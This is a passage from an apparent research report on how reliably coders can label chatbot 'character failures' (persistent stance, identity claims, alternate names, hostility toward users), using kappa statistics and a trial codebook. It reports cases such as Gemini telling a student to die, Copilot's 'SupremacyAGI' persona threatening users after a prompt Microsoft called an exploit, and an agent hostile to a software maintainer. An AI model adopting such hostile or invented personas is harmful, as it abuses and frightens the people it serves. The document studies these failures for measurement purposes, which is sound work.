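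Two of the study's other results support this reading. When the annotators received the transcript along with the report, kappa for the failure types fell from 0.81 to 0.68, which suggests that some of the earlier agreement came from hiding the material they disagreed about. When the models independently tagged the signals themselves, kappa was 0.65 for the chatbot's turns and 0.59 for the user's. Those figures are a better guide to how consistently the models read a conversation.

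The two-step method may still have made the labels more accurate. Pooling three models' tags could cancel out some individual errors, and a narrow question about one turn leaves less room for vague impressions. But Potts and Sudhof compared their annotators only with each other and didn't report agreement with humans, so we can't tell how much of the gain was real. The two models being compared had also refined their guidelines together on 1,000 conversations, and may have come to share the same mistakes. A fairer test would have each coder tag the turns alone and reach a verdict from those tags only.

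The data also limit what we can conclude from the study about character failures. In the larger sample of 100,000 conversations, 63 percent contained only one user message, so the "whole conversation" was often one question and one answer. The researchers had also excluded conversations marked in WildChat as adversarial or explicit. This suited their purpose but probably removed many of the exchanges in which a chatbot had taken on a strange persona.

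### Counting persistence

The most useful lesson of the turn-by-turn method may be that coders don't have to judge persistence. If they judge whether each reply is hostile or bizarre, a count can show whether the stance lasted. Both studies of human-like behaviour used their labels in roughly this way. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each reply with the next and found that a human-like reply made another more likely. Moore and colleagues found that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so.

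The second result also shows why the user's turns need their own codes. One user in the logs pasted a message into several conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. A coder who saw only the chatbot's replies might have concluded that the character was returning on its own.

When a rule counts hostile replies, agreement between coders depends on how reliably they recognise each one, and it also depends heavily on how many the rule requires. Suppose two coders each recognise a hostile reply 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, and a conversation contains three hostile replies in a row. If the rule requires all three, each coder will find the run only 73 percent of the time, and the two will disagree about 40 percent of the time. If the rule requires only two of the three, they will disagree about 5 percent of the time, but the rule would also include some conversations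 with less hostility.

### Agreement about hostility toward the user

Hostility is the marker with the least direct evidence. The closest existing label is "antisocial", which covers replies that are insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. It comes from *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a study of 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Annotators worked through whole conversations of about 30 turns and marked every chatbot turn for 16 behaviours, including antisocial replies.

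The study's training procedure is worth copying. Before starting on a group of labels, annotators practised on three invented conversations, and after each one they saw what they had got wrong and why. Only those who made mistakes on fewer than two turns of the last conversation could code antisocial replies. Finch and colleagues expected yes-or-no labels on single turns to be more reliable than scores on a scale, and concluded that their method measured separate aspects of a chatbot's behaviour better than scales or side-by-side comparisons did. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023), 1,634 chatbot replies from 108 of the conversations received two rounds of human annotation, so researchers can measure agreement turn by turn.

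However, even perfect agreement on "antisocial" would not show whether a chatbot's character had failed. The label covers a vulgar joke that the user enjoyed and a slur against people outside the conversation, as in most of Grok's notorious posts. The marker requires hostile remarks that are aimed at the user and belong together.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) comes closer to the first requirement. It sorts harmful behaviour by Replika, a companion chatbot, into six categories, including "verbal abuse & hate", "harassment & violence" and "relational transgression", which includes replies that dismiss the user's feelings. Replies expressing a single grudge could fall under all three. Coders who only assigned each reply to a category could agree on every reply without recording that the insult, the threat and the dismissal concerned the same complaint.

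The taxonomy also shows how provocation can complicate coding. In one popular challenge, Replika users gave the chatbot imaginary guns or knives to see what it would do. Annotators might easily code a reply in this game as violent but find it much harder to decide whether it expresses an attitude toward the user.

The self-harm code used by Moore and colleagues is a little more useful. It includes encouragement to commit suicide, so it would probably cover Gemini's message asking a student to die. But it applies to what a message encourages, whatever its tone, so it would also cover an adoring chatbot telling a user they could be together in death. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.479, though they had very few positive examples.

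### An estimate for each marker

The kappa estimates below are informed guesses that assume trained coders, a detailed codebook and both sides of the conversation. A study of the markers themselves could easily overturn these estimates.

| Marker | Closest evidence | Estimated kappa | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent stance | "The death spiral", 0.68 from transcripts; "the drift", 0.28 (Potts and Sudhof) | 0.5 to 0.7 if coders label each reply and count | Analogy only, from agreement between two models |
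| Identity claim | Sentience, 0.79 (Moore and colleagues) and 0.27 (Ibrahim and colleagues); personal history, 0.62 (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.6 to 0.8 | Partly direct, from human annotators |
| Alternate name | Personal history, 0.62 (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Above 0.8 for whether the chatbot uses a new name; lower for where the name came from | Analogy only |
| Coherent hostility toward the user | Platonic affinity, 0.11; romantic interest, 0.60; self-harm, 0.48 (Moore and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.6 | Analogy only |

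The estimate for identity claims is closer to the higher result because the detailed definitions that produced that result can be reused in a codebook. In Fraile Navarro's study of Paul, the coders' disagreements were also resolved once the question was more exact.

The agreement figure for names is high mostly because the task is simple. Two people reading the same transcript should nearly always agree on whether a chatbot has called itself Riley. Annotators need a separate question about where the name came from.

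Coherent hostility has the lowest estimate because coders must make two difficult judgments: whether a remark expresses an attitude toward the user, and whether several remarks express the same one. Coders might do better if they had to quote the words that state the grievance and mark each later reply that returns to it.

Twenty examples per marker would not be enough to test these figures. By the approximation in the earlier worked example, two coders with similar levels of agreement would need about 350 conversations to estimate kappa to within 0.10. Because hostility is rare, researchers would also have to add hostile examples and report agreement on those separately.

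## How well coders agree when they have only incident reports

Coders who work from a public incident database rarely have a transcript. They usually have an editor's short description and one or more news articles, which include only the quotes the journalist chose. Several research teams have measured how well people agree when they code AI incidents from written accounts. None coded the four markers, and their kappa values range from 0.31 to 1.00. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the coders read and whether they had already discussed their disagreements.

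### What a database record preserves

The AI Incident Database stores the text of each source as a separate report, and its editors write a much less detailed record from those reports. In their guide of October 2026, Atherton and McGregor ask editors for a title, a date, a one-paragraph description, and lists of who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which products were involved. The record has no field for the chatbot's words, the number of turns or the user's messages.

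They also advise editors to combine related details into a general phrase and usually to omit long lists of examples, so six hostile lines may become "hostile messages". That makes a record easier to read, but it removes much of what someone coding the markers would need, such as evidence that the six lines expressed one grievance.

The example description below follows the guide's pattern and is based on Gemini's message to the student in Michigan. It is not the database's own entry.

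In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot reportedly called a Michigan student a burden on society and asked him to die while he was using it for homework on ageing. The message reportedly frightened him. Google said the message violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

This is about 330 characters long, well within the usual 500. A coder could draw different conclusions from it, from an article that printed the whole message, and from the chat itself.

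| Marker | Description only | Article with the full message | Whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent stance | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable, because the hostile message ends the thread |
| Identity claim | Not determinable | Absent from the message, unknown for the other replies | Absent |
| Alternate name | Not determinable | Absent from the message, unknown for the other replies | Absent |
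| Coherent hostility toward the user | Probably present | Present | Present |

From the description, a coder can judge only hostility, and has to trust the editor's choice of phrases to do so. With the article, a coder can check the message itself for a name or an identity claim. But Gemini could have made such a claim in one of its 19 earlier replies. A coder would need the complete chat to rule that out, and few records are likely to have one attached.

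The database's copy of an article may also leave out parts of the original. The submission form has one field for the text and another for an image, which may just show the system or the place. If a newspaper printed an exchange as screenshots, the stored text will lack the chatbot's words unless the journalist also quoted them or an editor typed them in. A person can still read the exchange by following the link to the original page, but a language model that receives only the stored text cannot.

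Atherton and McGregor prefer official documents and independent reporting as the main source for a record. They accept a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. This is sensible for accuracy, but the longest excerpts often appear in users' posts, as with Yuanbao and Grok.

The guide also affects which conversations coders see. A false or offensive reply alone is not enough for a record, so editors look for something more, such as psychological injury, reliance on the answer or "repeated harmful interaction". That last phrase is the guide's closest description of persistence, but it applies equally to recurrence.

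Because of this rule, the database probably contains a higher share of prolonged episodes than ordinary chatbot use does. It will contain few lapses like Paul's, which puzzled his user but harmed no one. Kappa depends partly on how common a label is, so a kappa calculated from database records may not apply to other conversations.

### Missing prompts, missing turns and striking lines

Without the user's messages, coders can miss a reason to discount a marker. A coder who saw only Grok's reply would correctly mark "MechaHitler" as an alternate name, but wouldn't know that a user had reportedly suggested it.

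Turns missing from an incident report mostly make it harder to judge whether the behavior persisted. A journalist quoting Yuanbao's insults would write much the same article whether they came in a row or were scattered through the session. Two coders reading that article would probably agree on the same label in both cases, but it would be wrong in one of them.

Journalists sometimes combine several conversations too. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) use disinformation campaigns to show how journalists may merge separate events into a larger story and leave out the details that would distinguish them. Coverage of Bing's chatbot in February 2023 had a similar problem when it listed hostile lines that different people had received.

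Reporters with limited space will choose the strangest lines, so a threat or a lurid new name is more likely to appear in print than the polite replies around it. Coders can therefore confirm from an article that a marker was present much more easily than they can confirm that it was absent. They need a rule for articles that give no evidence either way, and their agreement may depend on that rule more than on anything else.

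Suppose two coders check 100 reports for alternate names. Both find one in the same 20 reports, and the other 80 contain no information about names. One coder marks those 80 "absent" and the other marks them "not determinable". The coders have read every report in the same way, but their labels match on only 20 of the 100. Agreement expected by chance is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.96, or about 0.17.

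Kappa rises to 1 if both coders mark features that a report doesn't mention as "not determinable", or if both mark them as "absent". "Not determinable" is the better code because coders can't tell from the reports that a feature was absent. Some of the 80 chatbots, for example, may have used a new name that no journalist mentioned.

Paeth and colleagues divide the missing information into what outsiders cannot get and what nobody can get. A company may have the full log of a conversation and keep it private, as Tencent presumably did with Yuanbao. But logs of a system's inputs and outputs can also be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

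Incident reports also often omit the assigned persona, which coders need to judge both names and identity claims. Coders cannot safely infer the persona from today's version of the product. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, so a coder would need to know how the provider had set up the chatbot on the day of the incident.

### Two reviewers and ten incidents

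The most direct test of coding from database reports is a pilot study of only 10 incidents, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on each incident. MIT told them to rely only on those reports and to ignore anything they already knew about an incident.

For each incident, the reviewers rated the severity of ten types of harm, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. They also chose a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. Because both scales have an order, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement:

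weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Agreement was 0.31 for harm severity, which is "fair" on a conventional scale that MIT cites, and 0.56 for risk level, which is "moderate".

MIT suggests that the reviewers' different levels of experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgment all contributed to the disagreement. Another possible cause is that most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten harm types. If so, most severity ratings would be at the bottom of the scale, which can lower kappa just as rare labels do.

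Ten incidents are far too few to establish how well coders agree. The 100 severity ratings, ten per incident, are not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands one incident may get several of its ratings wrong. For unordered categories with one label per incident, MIT counted exact matches, so changing a single label moves the score by ten percentage points.

The sample also included at least one incident from each of the seven domains of AI risk, so it cannot show how people code hostile chatbots in particular. It does show that two qualified people can read the same reports and disagree a lot about questions of degree. Whether a series of remarks adds up to one hostile attitude is also a question of degree.

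### What the pilot shows about model coders

MIT ran the pilot mainly to check whether language models could do the coding, since its tracker relies on them. The two reviewers discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for every rating. MIT then compared eight models' labels with the consensus labels. Every model's labels for causes matched the consensus more closely than the reviewers' original labels had matched each other.

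This comparison favors the models. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on only 68 percent of the questions, because both will be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. If they then discuss the questions and reach the correct answers, a model that is right 70 percent of the time will score above the "human baseline" of 68 percent, even though it is less accurate than either reviewer.

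The models did worst on risk levels. Four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. One of the four was Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the model the tracker was using, so newer models don't always code better. MIT then had Opus 4.6 analyze the models' mistakes and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline in every category.

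That result may overstate the improvement, because MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to develop them. It plans to hold back other incidents for later checks. The improvement still suggests that some of the models' errors came from vague definitions. A codebook for the markers could avoid such errors by specifying what counts as a name or an identity claim.

MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94 percent of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. A coder that changes its answer on a second reading can't be reliable, so repeating the ratings is an easy first check, although a model that makes the same mistake every time would also pass.

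### Why other studies report higher agreement

Four other studies reported higher agreement. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of failure and reported a kappa of 0.71. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reported 0.84 for failures in software that combines several AI components. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), from Microsoft, reported 0.89 for breakdowns in the computing service that runs language models. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified failures by the part of the system responsible and reported the highest value, 1.00.

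| Study | What the coders read | Incidents used to measure agreement | Discussion beforehand | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Raw database reports | 10 | None | 0.31 and 0.56 (weighted) |
| Gao and colleagues | Database incidents | Two rounds of 50, out of 874 | After each round | 0.71 |
| Paul and Nandy | Incident reports with a root-cause analysis | 150 | Two rounds of reconciliation | 0.84 |
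| Ranganathan and colleagues | Internal records, including logs | 31 of 156 | A pilot on about a fifth of the incidents | 0.89 |
| Bajaj | Incident descriptions | 20 of 50 | None | 1.00 |

Prior discussion explains part of the difference. The two coders in Gao and colleagues' study coded and discussed 50 incidents, then another 50, before they reported 0.71. They then coded the remaining incidents in batches of 100, settling disagreements after each batch. This is a good way to produce a careful dataset, but new coders with the same codebook would probably agree less, because they wouldn't have worked through 100 incidents together first.

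The categories were also broad. Coders could assign more than one to an incident, and they gave half of all incidents the label for a model's reliability and robustness. A hostile chatbot would probably have gone under "harmful, biased or inappropriate content", which applied to 283 incidents. Coders could agree that a message belongs in that category without agreeing that it expresses a grudge.

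Paul and Nandy measured agreement of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciliation. If they used the same incidents they had just reconciled, the figure is partly a result of the two researchers persuading each other.

The engineering studies also had much better documents. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause. Ranganathan and colleagues had logs, measurements of the running system and the reports that engineers write after a breakdown, and they checked their data with the engineers. In these studies, a specialist had often worked out what went wrong before coding began, so the coders mainly sorted the specialists' conclusions.

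Aviation has a similar advantage. Pittaras and McGregor contrast its long history of mandatory incident reports, which include analytical findings, with AI incidents, where outsiders have only public information. Coders in such a field can start from an investigator's account of events. A news article about a hostile chatbot may include only a screenshot and a company's apology. High agreement in a field with proper investigations would therefore be a poor guide to how well coders would agree on the four markers.

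Some rules produce agreement without making the labels more accurate. When an incident had several contributing causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Any two careful readers can get the same answer with that rule, even if the first cause isn't the most important. Similarly, coders could agree perfectly by taking the chatbot's first quoted line as its stance, but their labels would mostly reflect how journalists open their stories.

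The second rater, an engineer at Meta, agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents after receiving only their descriptions and definitions of the six classes. Internal logs cannot explain this result, because the real incidents came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and the press. The rater worked without prior discussion, which makes this a stricter test than the others in one respect.

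However, a description can make an incident easier to classify than its sources would. Bajaj also wrote a simple program that searched the titles and descriptions for keywords and assigned the expected class to 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same incidents, so this is not a fair test of the program, but it suggests that the descriptions contained fairly clear clues to the right class. As with the shared reports in Potts and Sudhof's study of transcripts, much of the interpretation may have happened before the raters began.

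Bajaj discloses that the rater had also written one of the cited papers. Two people who work on the same problem may already share ideas about where one type of failure ends and another begins. A coder from outside the field would test the definitions better.

Small samples add further uncertainty. If the true rate of agreement were 86 percent, two raters would agree on 20 incidents in a row about one time in twenty. With Bajaj's chance agreement of 0.21, 86 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82. Ranganathan and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.75 to 1.00 for their kappa of 0.89. That kappa probably reflects just two disagreements in 31 incidents.

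Finally, the engineering categories are easier to recognise than hostility. In 115 of the 156 Microsoft incidents, the system returned the same numbered server error, which coders can identify without judging intent. Of these studies, MIT's seems the best guide to how well two new coders would agree on news reports, and Gao and colleagues' shows how well they might agree after practice and discussion.

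### How annotators record doubt

The two main annotation schemes in the AI Incident Database handle disagreement and missing facts differently. The CSET framework uses two annotators, which can catch slips and reveal vague definitions, but both work from the same reports, so they can't recover conversation turns that the reports leave out.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework developed during a year of annotating about 100 incidents. It separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering. People identify tangible harm more consistently because a third party can observe and verify it. When a child cries at a violent video, an observer can see the video and the tears but not the psychological harm.

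The markers divide in a similar way. A new name is like a tangible harm, since a second coder can point to it in the report. Judging whether an insult and a curt refusal belong to the same grievance is more like judging an intangible harm, and Hoffmann and Frase note that reasonable people often disagree about intangible harms.

Paeth and colleagues report that CSET reduced the variation between annotators by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and procedures. It also added questions about the setting of an incident to direct annotators to the essential details. These changes did not eliminate the variation, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Coders of hostility will have the same difficulty, because a reply that seems rude to one person may seem merely efficient to another. English-speaking readers also read Yuanbao's insults only in translation.

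Annotators using the GMF taxonomy record how sure they are of each label. They mark it "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they think it more likely than usual, and they can explain their reasoning in a comment. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor describe, experts with doctoral-level knowledge of machine learning or AI safety marked 48.68 percent of their labels "known" and 51.32 percent "potential".

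About half of the labels were informed guesses. Coders should have to guess less about the markers when a journalist quotes the chatbot, because they can identify the markers from its words without knowing the cause.

"Potential" would still be useful when a journalist describes something without quoting it. If a journalist writes that a chatbot "kept insulting" a user but quotes only one insult, persistence is potentially present. If the article includes one insult and no information about the rest of the conversation, persistence is not determinable. Without the "potential" option, some coders would record a marker as present based on the journalist's description, and others would refuse to.

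The extra label adds a source of disagreement, because coders can agree that a stance lasted but disagree about how certain that is. Researchers would need to report agreement on the marker and on the level of confidence separately.

In the GMF procedure, annotators infer how a system works by looking up earlier incidents with similar systems and using the labels that others gave them. This is reasonable for guessing what kind of model a translation service probably uses, but it would be risky for the markers, because a coder who had just read the old records about Bing would look for signs of Sydney in a new complaint. MIT's rule against outside knowledge is safer, although it is hard to enforce for famous cases, and a language model used as a coder may have been trained on the coverage.

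### Likely agreement on each marker

Names are the most promising marker for coding from reports because journalists like to quote them and coders can recognise them quickly. When an article prints a new name for the chatbot, coders should agree nearly as well as they would with a transcript. They will probably disagree most about reports that do not mention names and about whether the user suggested the name.

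Agreement on identity claims depends heavily on whether the article quotes the chatbot or paraphrases it. Two coders who read that a shopping assistant "claimed to be human" will both record an identity claim. If the article instead quotes the assistant talking about its mother, one coder may record a claim and the other may take the remark as a joke. A paraphrase can therefore raise agreement because the journalist has already interpreted the remark, but the coders cannot check whether that interpretation was right.

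Coders may agree about persistence mainly because they mark it "not determinable". If they did this for 90 of 100 reports and disagreed about half of the remaining ten, raw agreement would be 95 percent, but that would be very little evidence that they can recognise a persistent stance. A study should report agreement separately for the reports that contain enough text to judge.

Coherent hostility is likely to be the least reliable marker here, as it was with transcripts. Two new coders might agree about as well as MIT's reviewers, whose values were 0.31 and 0.56, though this is a guess based on a different task. Selective quotation could make the coders agree more, because hostility will look more coherent than it was if a journalist prints only the three remarks that express one grievance.

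Researchers could test this by having one group of coders read the news coverage of a conversation and another group read the transcript. Agreement within each group would measure reliability, and comparing the groups would show how much the coverage misleads coders. The material for a small study already exists, because Le Jeune and colleagues collected 68 problematic conversations with public text, and journalists wrote about at least some of them. Gemini's message would be a good first case, since the complete chat and the articles about it are public.

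## Combining the markers into a coding rule

To label whole conversations, coders need a written definition of each marker and a rule for combining the four codes into one verdict. The codebook below is an untested illustration, and a pilot would probably change much of it.

### A trial codebook

*Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, a reader's notes on a guide to coding text in teams, lists six parts of a codebook entry: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends defining labels by observable behaviour, giving borderline examples, and telling annotators what to ignore.

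In this codebook, coders judge one conversation at a time and use only the sources in front of them. They enter "present" if they can quote the chatbot, and "potential" if a journalist or user describes the behaviour without quoting it. They enter "absent" only if they can check all of the chatbot's messages in that conversation. Otherwise the code is "not determinable".

| Marker | What counts | What does not count | Quotation required | When to enter "not determinable" |
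|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent stance | The same hostile or bizarre stance in at least two of three consecutive chatbot replies | A role the user asked for; a formatting loop; similar replies to different users | Both replies, and the user's messages before them | The text ends too soon, or leaves out the replies in between |
| Identity claim | A statement that it is someone or something other than its assigned persona | A name alone; a figure of speech; a line the provider scripted | The claim, and a source for the assigned persona | The source prints only some replies and none makes a claim, or the assigned persona is unknown |
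| Alternate name | A name the chatbot uses as its own and the provider did not give it | A name the user supplied; the provider's code name; a name for another character | The sentence with the name, and the user's message before it | The source prints only some replies and none has a new name, or it omits the user's message before the name |
| Coherent hostility toward the user | At least two hostile remarks that express the same grievance or accusation against the person the chatbot is dealing with | A curt refusal; an attack on outsiders; insults the user asked for | Both remarks, including the words that state the grievance | The source prints only some replies and none is hostile |

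The threshold of two replies in three is arbitrary. Allowing one missed reply reduces disagreement between coders, but it also admits some short outbursts. A persistent stance still counts if the user provoked it, but not if the user directly asked for the role. Coders should quote any such request in a separate field so that researchers who want to include prompts such as DAN can find those cases.

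Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, produced a good borderline case in February 2024. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* reports that users sent it a prompt complaining about its "new name, SupremacyAGI" and about having to worship it. In one reply quoted by Neowin, Copilot said its name was SupremacyAGI, called itself the user's master and threatened "severe consequences" for disobedience. Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature".

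To code the name marker, the coder checks whether the chatbot used the name for itself, whether the provider gave it that name, and whether the user mentioned it first. Copilot used the name, but the user had supplied it, so the marker is absent from this reply. The threat still counts toward hostility because the prompt didn't ask for one. If the article had printed only Copilot's reply, the coder could not have known who introduced the name and should have entered "not determinable".

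The rule excludes scripted lines because of Olive's talk of its mother. University of Sydney (2026) suggests that a customer's date of birth probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of fixed questions and answers. Coders can apply this exclusion only if a source mentions the script, so they should record which sources they had and revisit their coding if an explanation appears later.

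### The four rules applied to the cases

Each of the four rules below makes a different demand on the codes:

- "Any one" requires one marker.
- "At least two" requires any two.
- "All four" requires every marker.
- "Persistence plus one other" requires a persistent stance and any other marker.

To handle missing information, a coder can work out each verdict twice, first treating every "potential" and "not determinable" code as absent, then treating them all as present. The verdict stands if the two results agree and is "not determinable" if they differ.

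The trial codebook changes several codes from the earlier case table. "MechaHitler" now counts only as a name, so Grok no longer gets two markers for one word. The software maintainer now counts as the target of the agent's hostility. Thompson's row now covers only his conversation with Riley and excludes the angry farewell. The "absent" codes for Roose's conversation remain because coders can check them against the full public transcript.

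| Case | Any one | At least two | All four | Persistence plus one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing with Roose | Yes | Not determinable | No | Not determinable |
| Bing with Thompson, as Riley | Yes | Yes | Not determinable | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | Not determinable | No | Not determinable |
| Grok, in one thread, if the user did not supply the name | Yes | Not determinable | No | Not determinable |
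| Yuanbao | Yes | Not determinable | Not determinable | Not determinable |
| Olive, if staff wrote all the reported lines | No | No | No | No |
| Software agent, if its posts count as one exchange | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule that requires only one marker labels almost everything a character failure, including Gemini's single message, so the label would mean little more than that a chatbot did something alarming.

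If the rule requires all four markers, no case gets a "yes". Thompson's case would get one only if a coder merged his sessions, a mistake the one-conversation limit should prevent. Bing's conversation with Roose also gets a "no", although it meets the working definition.

"At least two" and "persistence plus one other" give the same verdicts here. They would differ if a chatbot made an identity claim and used a new name without keeping up a hostile or bizarre stance. Grok comes close to this, because a codebook could count "MechaHitler" as both a name and an identity claim. "At least two" would then give a "yes" for a single reply, while "persistence plus one other" would remain undetermined.

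Two other verdicts depend on details that differ between news reports. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that Yuanbao insulted a user twice within two hours and that the user posted screenshots and a recording. EyeShenzhen (2026) describes a screenshot of the full conversation. Neither account gives the number of replies between the insults. If there were none, the stance persisted under the trial definition, and the case would pass both middle rules.

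Woolworths' explanation covered Olive's responses about birthdays. RNZ (2026) also quotes someone on X who said that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person". If staff did not script that claim, the right code is "potential", and the "any one" rule would return "not determinable" instead of "no".

The choice between the two middle rules has a parallel in psychiatry. A diagnosis of a major depressive episode requires five of nine symptoms, including sadness or loss of pleasure. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* notes that two people with the diagnosis may still share no symptom, because some criteria cover opposites, such as agitation and slowing. Researchers counted 1,030 combinations of symptoms in one sample of 3,703 outpatients.

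Four markers allow far fewer combinations, but the problem is similar. Eleven combinations satisfy "at least two", and two conversations can meet that rule without sharing a marker, one through a name and an identity claim and the other through persistence and hostility. Requiring "persistence plus one other" leaves seven combinations, all of which include persistence.

Of these four rules, "persistence plus one other" therefore fits the working definition best, but it has two gaps. It would exclude Roose's conversation if the transcript contained no identity claim, because a persistent stance would then be the only marker. It would also exclude a chatbot that calmly presented itself as somebody else for an hour. The codebook could close the second gap by counting a maintained identity claim as a persistent stance.

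### How errors in the codes affect the verdict

Suppose two coders each judge every marker correctly 90 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The conversation contains all four markers. Under "all four", a coder says yes only after finding every one:

chance that one coder says yes = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

chance that both say yes = 0.656 × 0.656 = 0.430

chance that both say no = 0.344 × 0.344 = 0.118

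agreement = 0.430 + 0.118 = 0.548, or about 55 percent

Under the "at least two" rule, a coder says no only after finding one marker or none. The chance of finding none is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The chance of finding exactly one is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0036, because any of the four markers could be the one found. Each coder therefore says yes 99.63 percent of the time, and the two agree about 99 percent of the time.

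The result is worse if the conversation contains exactly two markers. A coder can now miss a real marker or record one that isn't there. A "no" under "at least two" can arise in three ways:

misses both real markers and adds none = 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081

finds one real marker and adds none = 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.1458

misses both real markers and adds one false one = 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018

These add up to 0.156, so each coder says yes 84.4 percent of the time. Agreement is 0.844 × 0.844 + 0.156 × 0.156 = 0.737, or about 74 percent. The same method gives the other values below. The conversation with two markers contains persistence and one other marker.

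| Rule | No markers present | Two present | All four present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 55% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two | 90% | 74% | 99% |
| All four | Over 99.9% | 98% | 55% |
| Persistence plus one other | 95% | 71% | 82% |

Coders usually agree least when one mistake can change the verdict. The "at least two" rule works well on extreme cases and poorly on those that just qualify, which may be the ones researchers most need help with. The "persistence plus one other" rule has an extra weakness, because a mistake about persistence can reverse the verdict even when the conversation contains all four markers.

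In 1,000 conversations with no markers, a coder would wrongly report a character failure about 344 times under "any one", 52 times under "at least two", 27 times under "persistence plus one other", and almost never under "all four". If character failures are rare, even 27 false alarms could outnumber the real cases.

### Why real errors are not independent

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* uses the same multiplication for medical tests that must all be positive. It describes independence as a common assumption that simplifies the mathematics and warns that real test results may be correlated. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence makes the second test better at detecting cases the first test caught and worse at detecting those it missed.

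A coder's errors on the four markers probably depend on one another. Someone who overlooks a user's request for role-play may miscode the stance, the name and the identity claim together. In an extreme case, each coder gets all four markers right in 90 percent of conversations and all four wrong in the rest. When all four markers are present, coders then agree 82 percent of the time under every rule. If errors on the markers were independent, agreement would be 55 percent for "all four" and 99 percent for "at least two".

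Errors can also be correlated between coders. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, note that raters who judge the same patients tend to make correlated decisions, partly because of shared training and the features of particular patients. In the extreme case, two coders who each get a tenth of their codes wrong would make all their errors on the same reports and agree perfectly.

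Raters can agree fairly well on the items in a checklist and still agree poorly on the overall verdict. Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, had three emergency specialists use a hospital checklist to judge whether 117 patients had needed a urinary catheter. The checklist had an "any one" rule, so any of its nine valid reasons was enough. Across the individual items, the senior specialist's kappa with the other two was 0.63 and 0.71. For the overall verdict, kappa among all three was only 0.20.

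From the same records, the specialists would have reported 1, 10 and 30 patients without a valid reason. Much of the difference came from a few items. One specialist ticked "neurogenic bladder" (a bladder problem caused by nerve damage) for 44 patients, and another never ticked it. When Çetin and Danış replaced the first specialist's answers on that item with the senior specialist's, the gap between the highest and lowest counts fell from 30-fold to 6-fold.

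The specialists had received one-line descriptions and no joint training, though kappa fell partly because catheters without a valid reason were rare. A vague definition of an identity claim could similarly reduce agreement, since one generous coder would mark many conversations as positive on that marker alone.

### The effect of rarity

In both columns below, two coders read 200 reports and disagree on eight. The only difference is how often the marker occurs.

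| | Rare marker | Common marker |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 6 | 96 |
| Both say no | 186 | 96 |
| Only the first says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 60% | 96% |
| Negative agreement | 98% | 96% |

For the rare marker, each coder says yes to 10 of the 200 reports, or 5 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. For the common marker, each coder says yes to half of the reports, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92.

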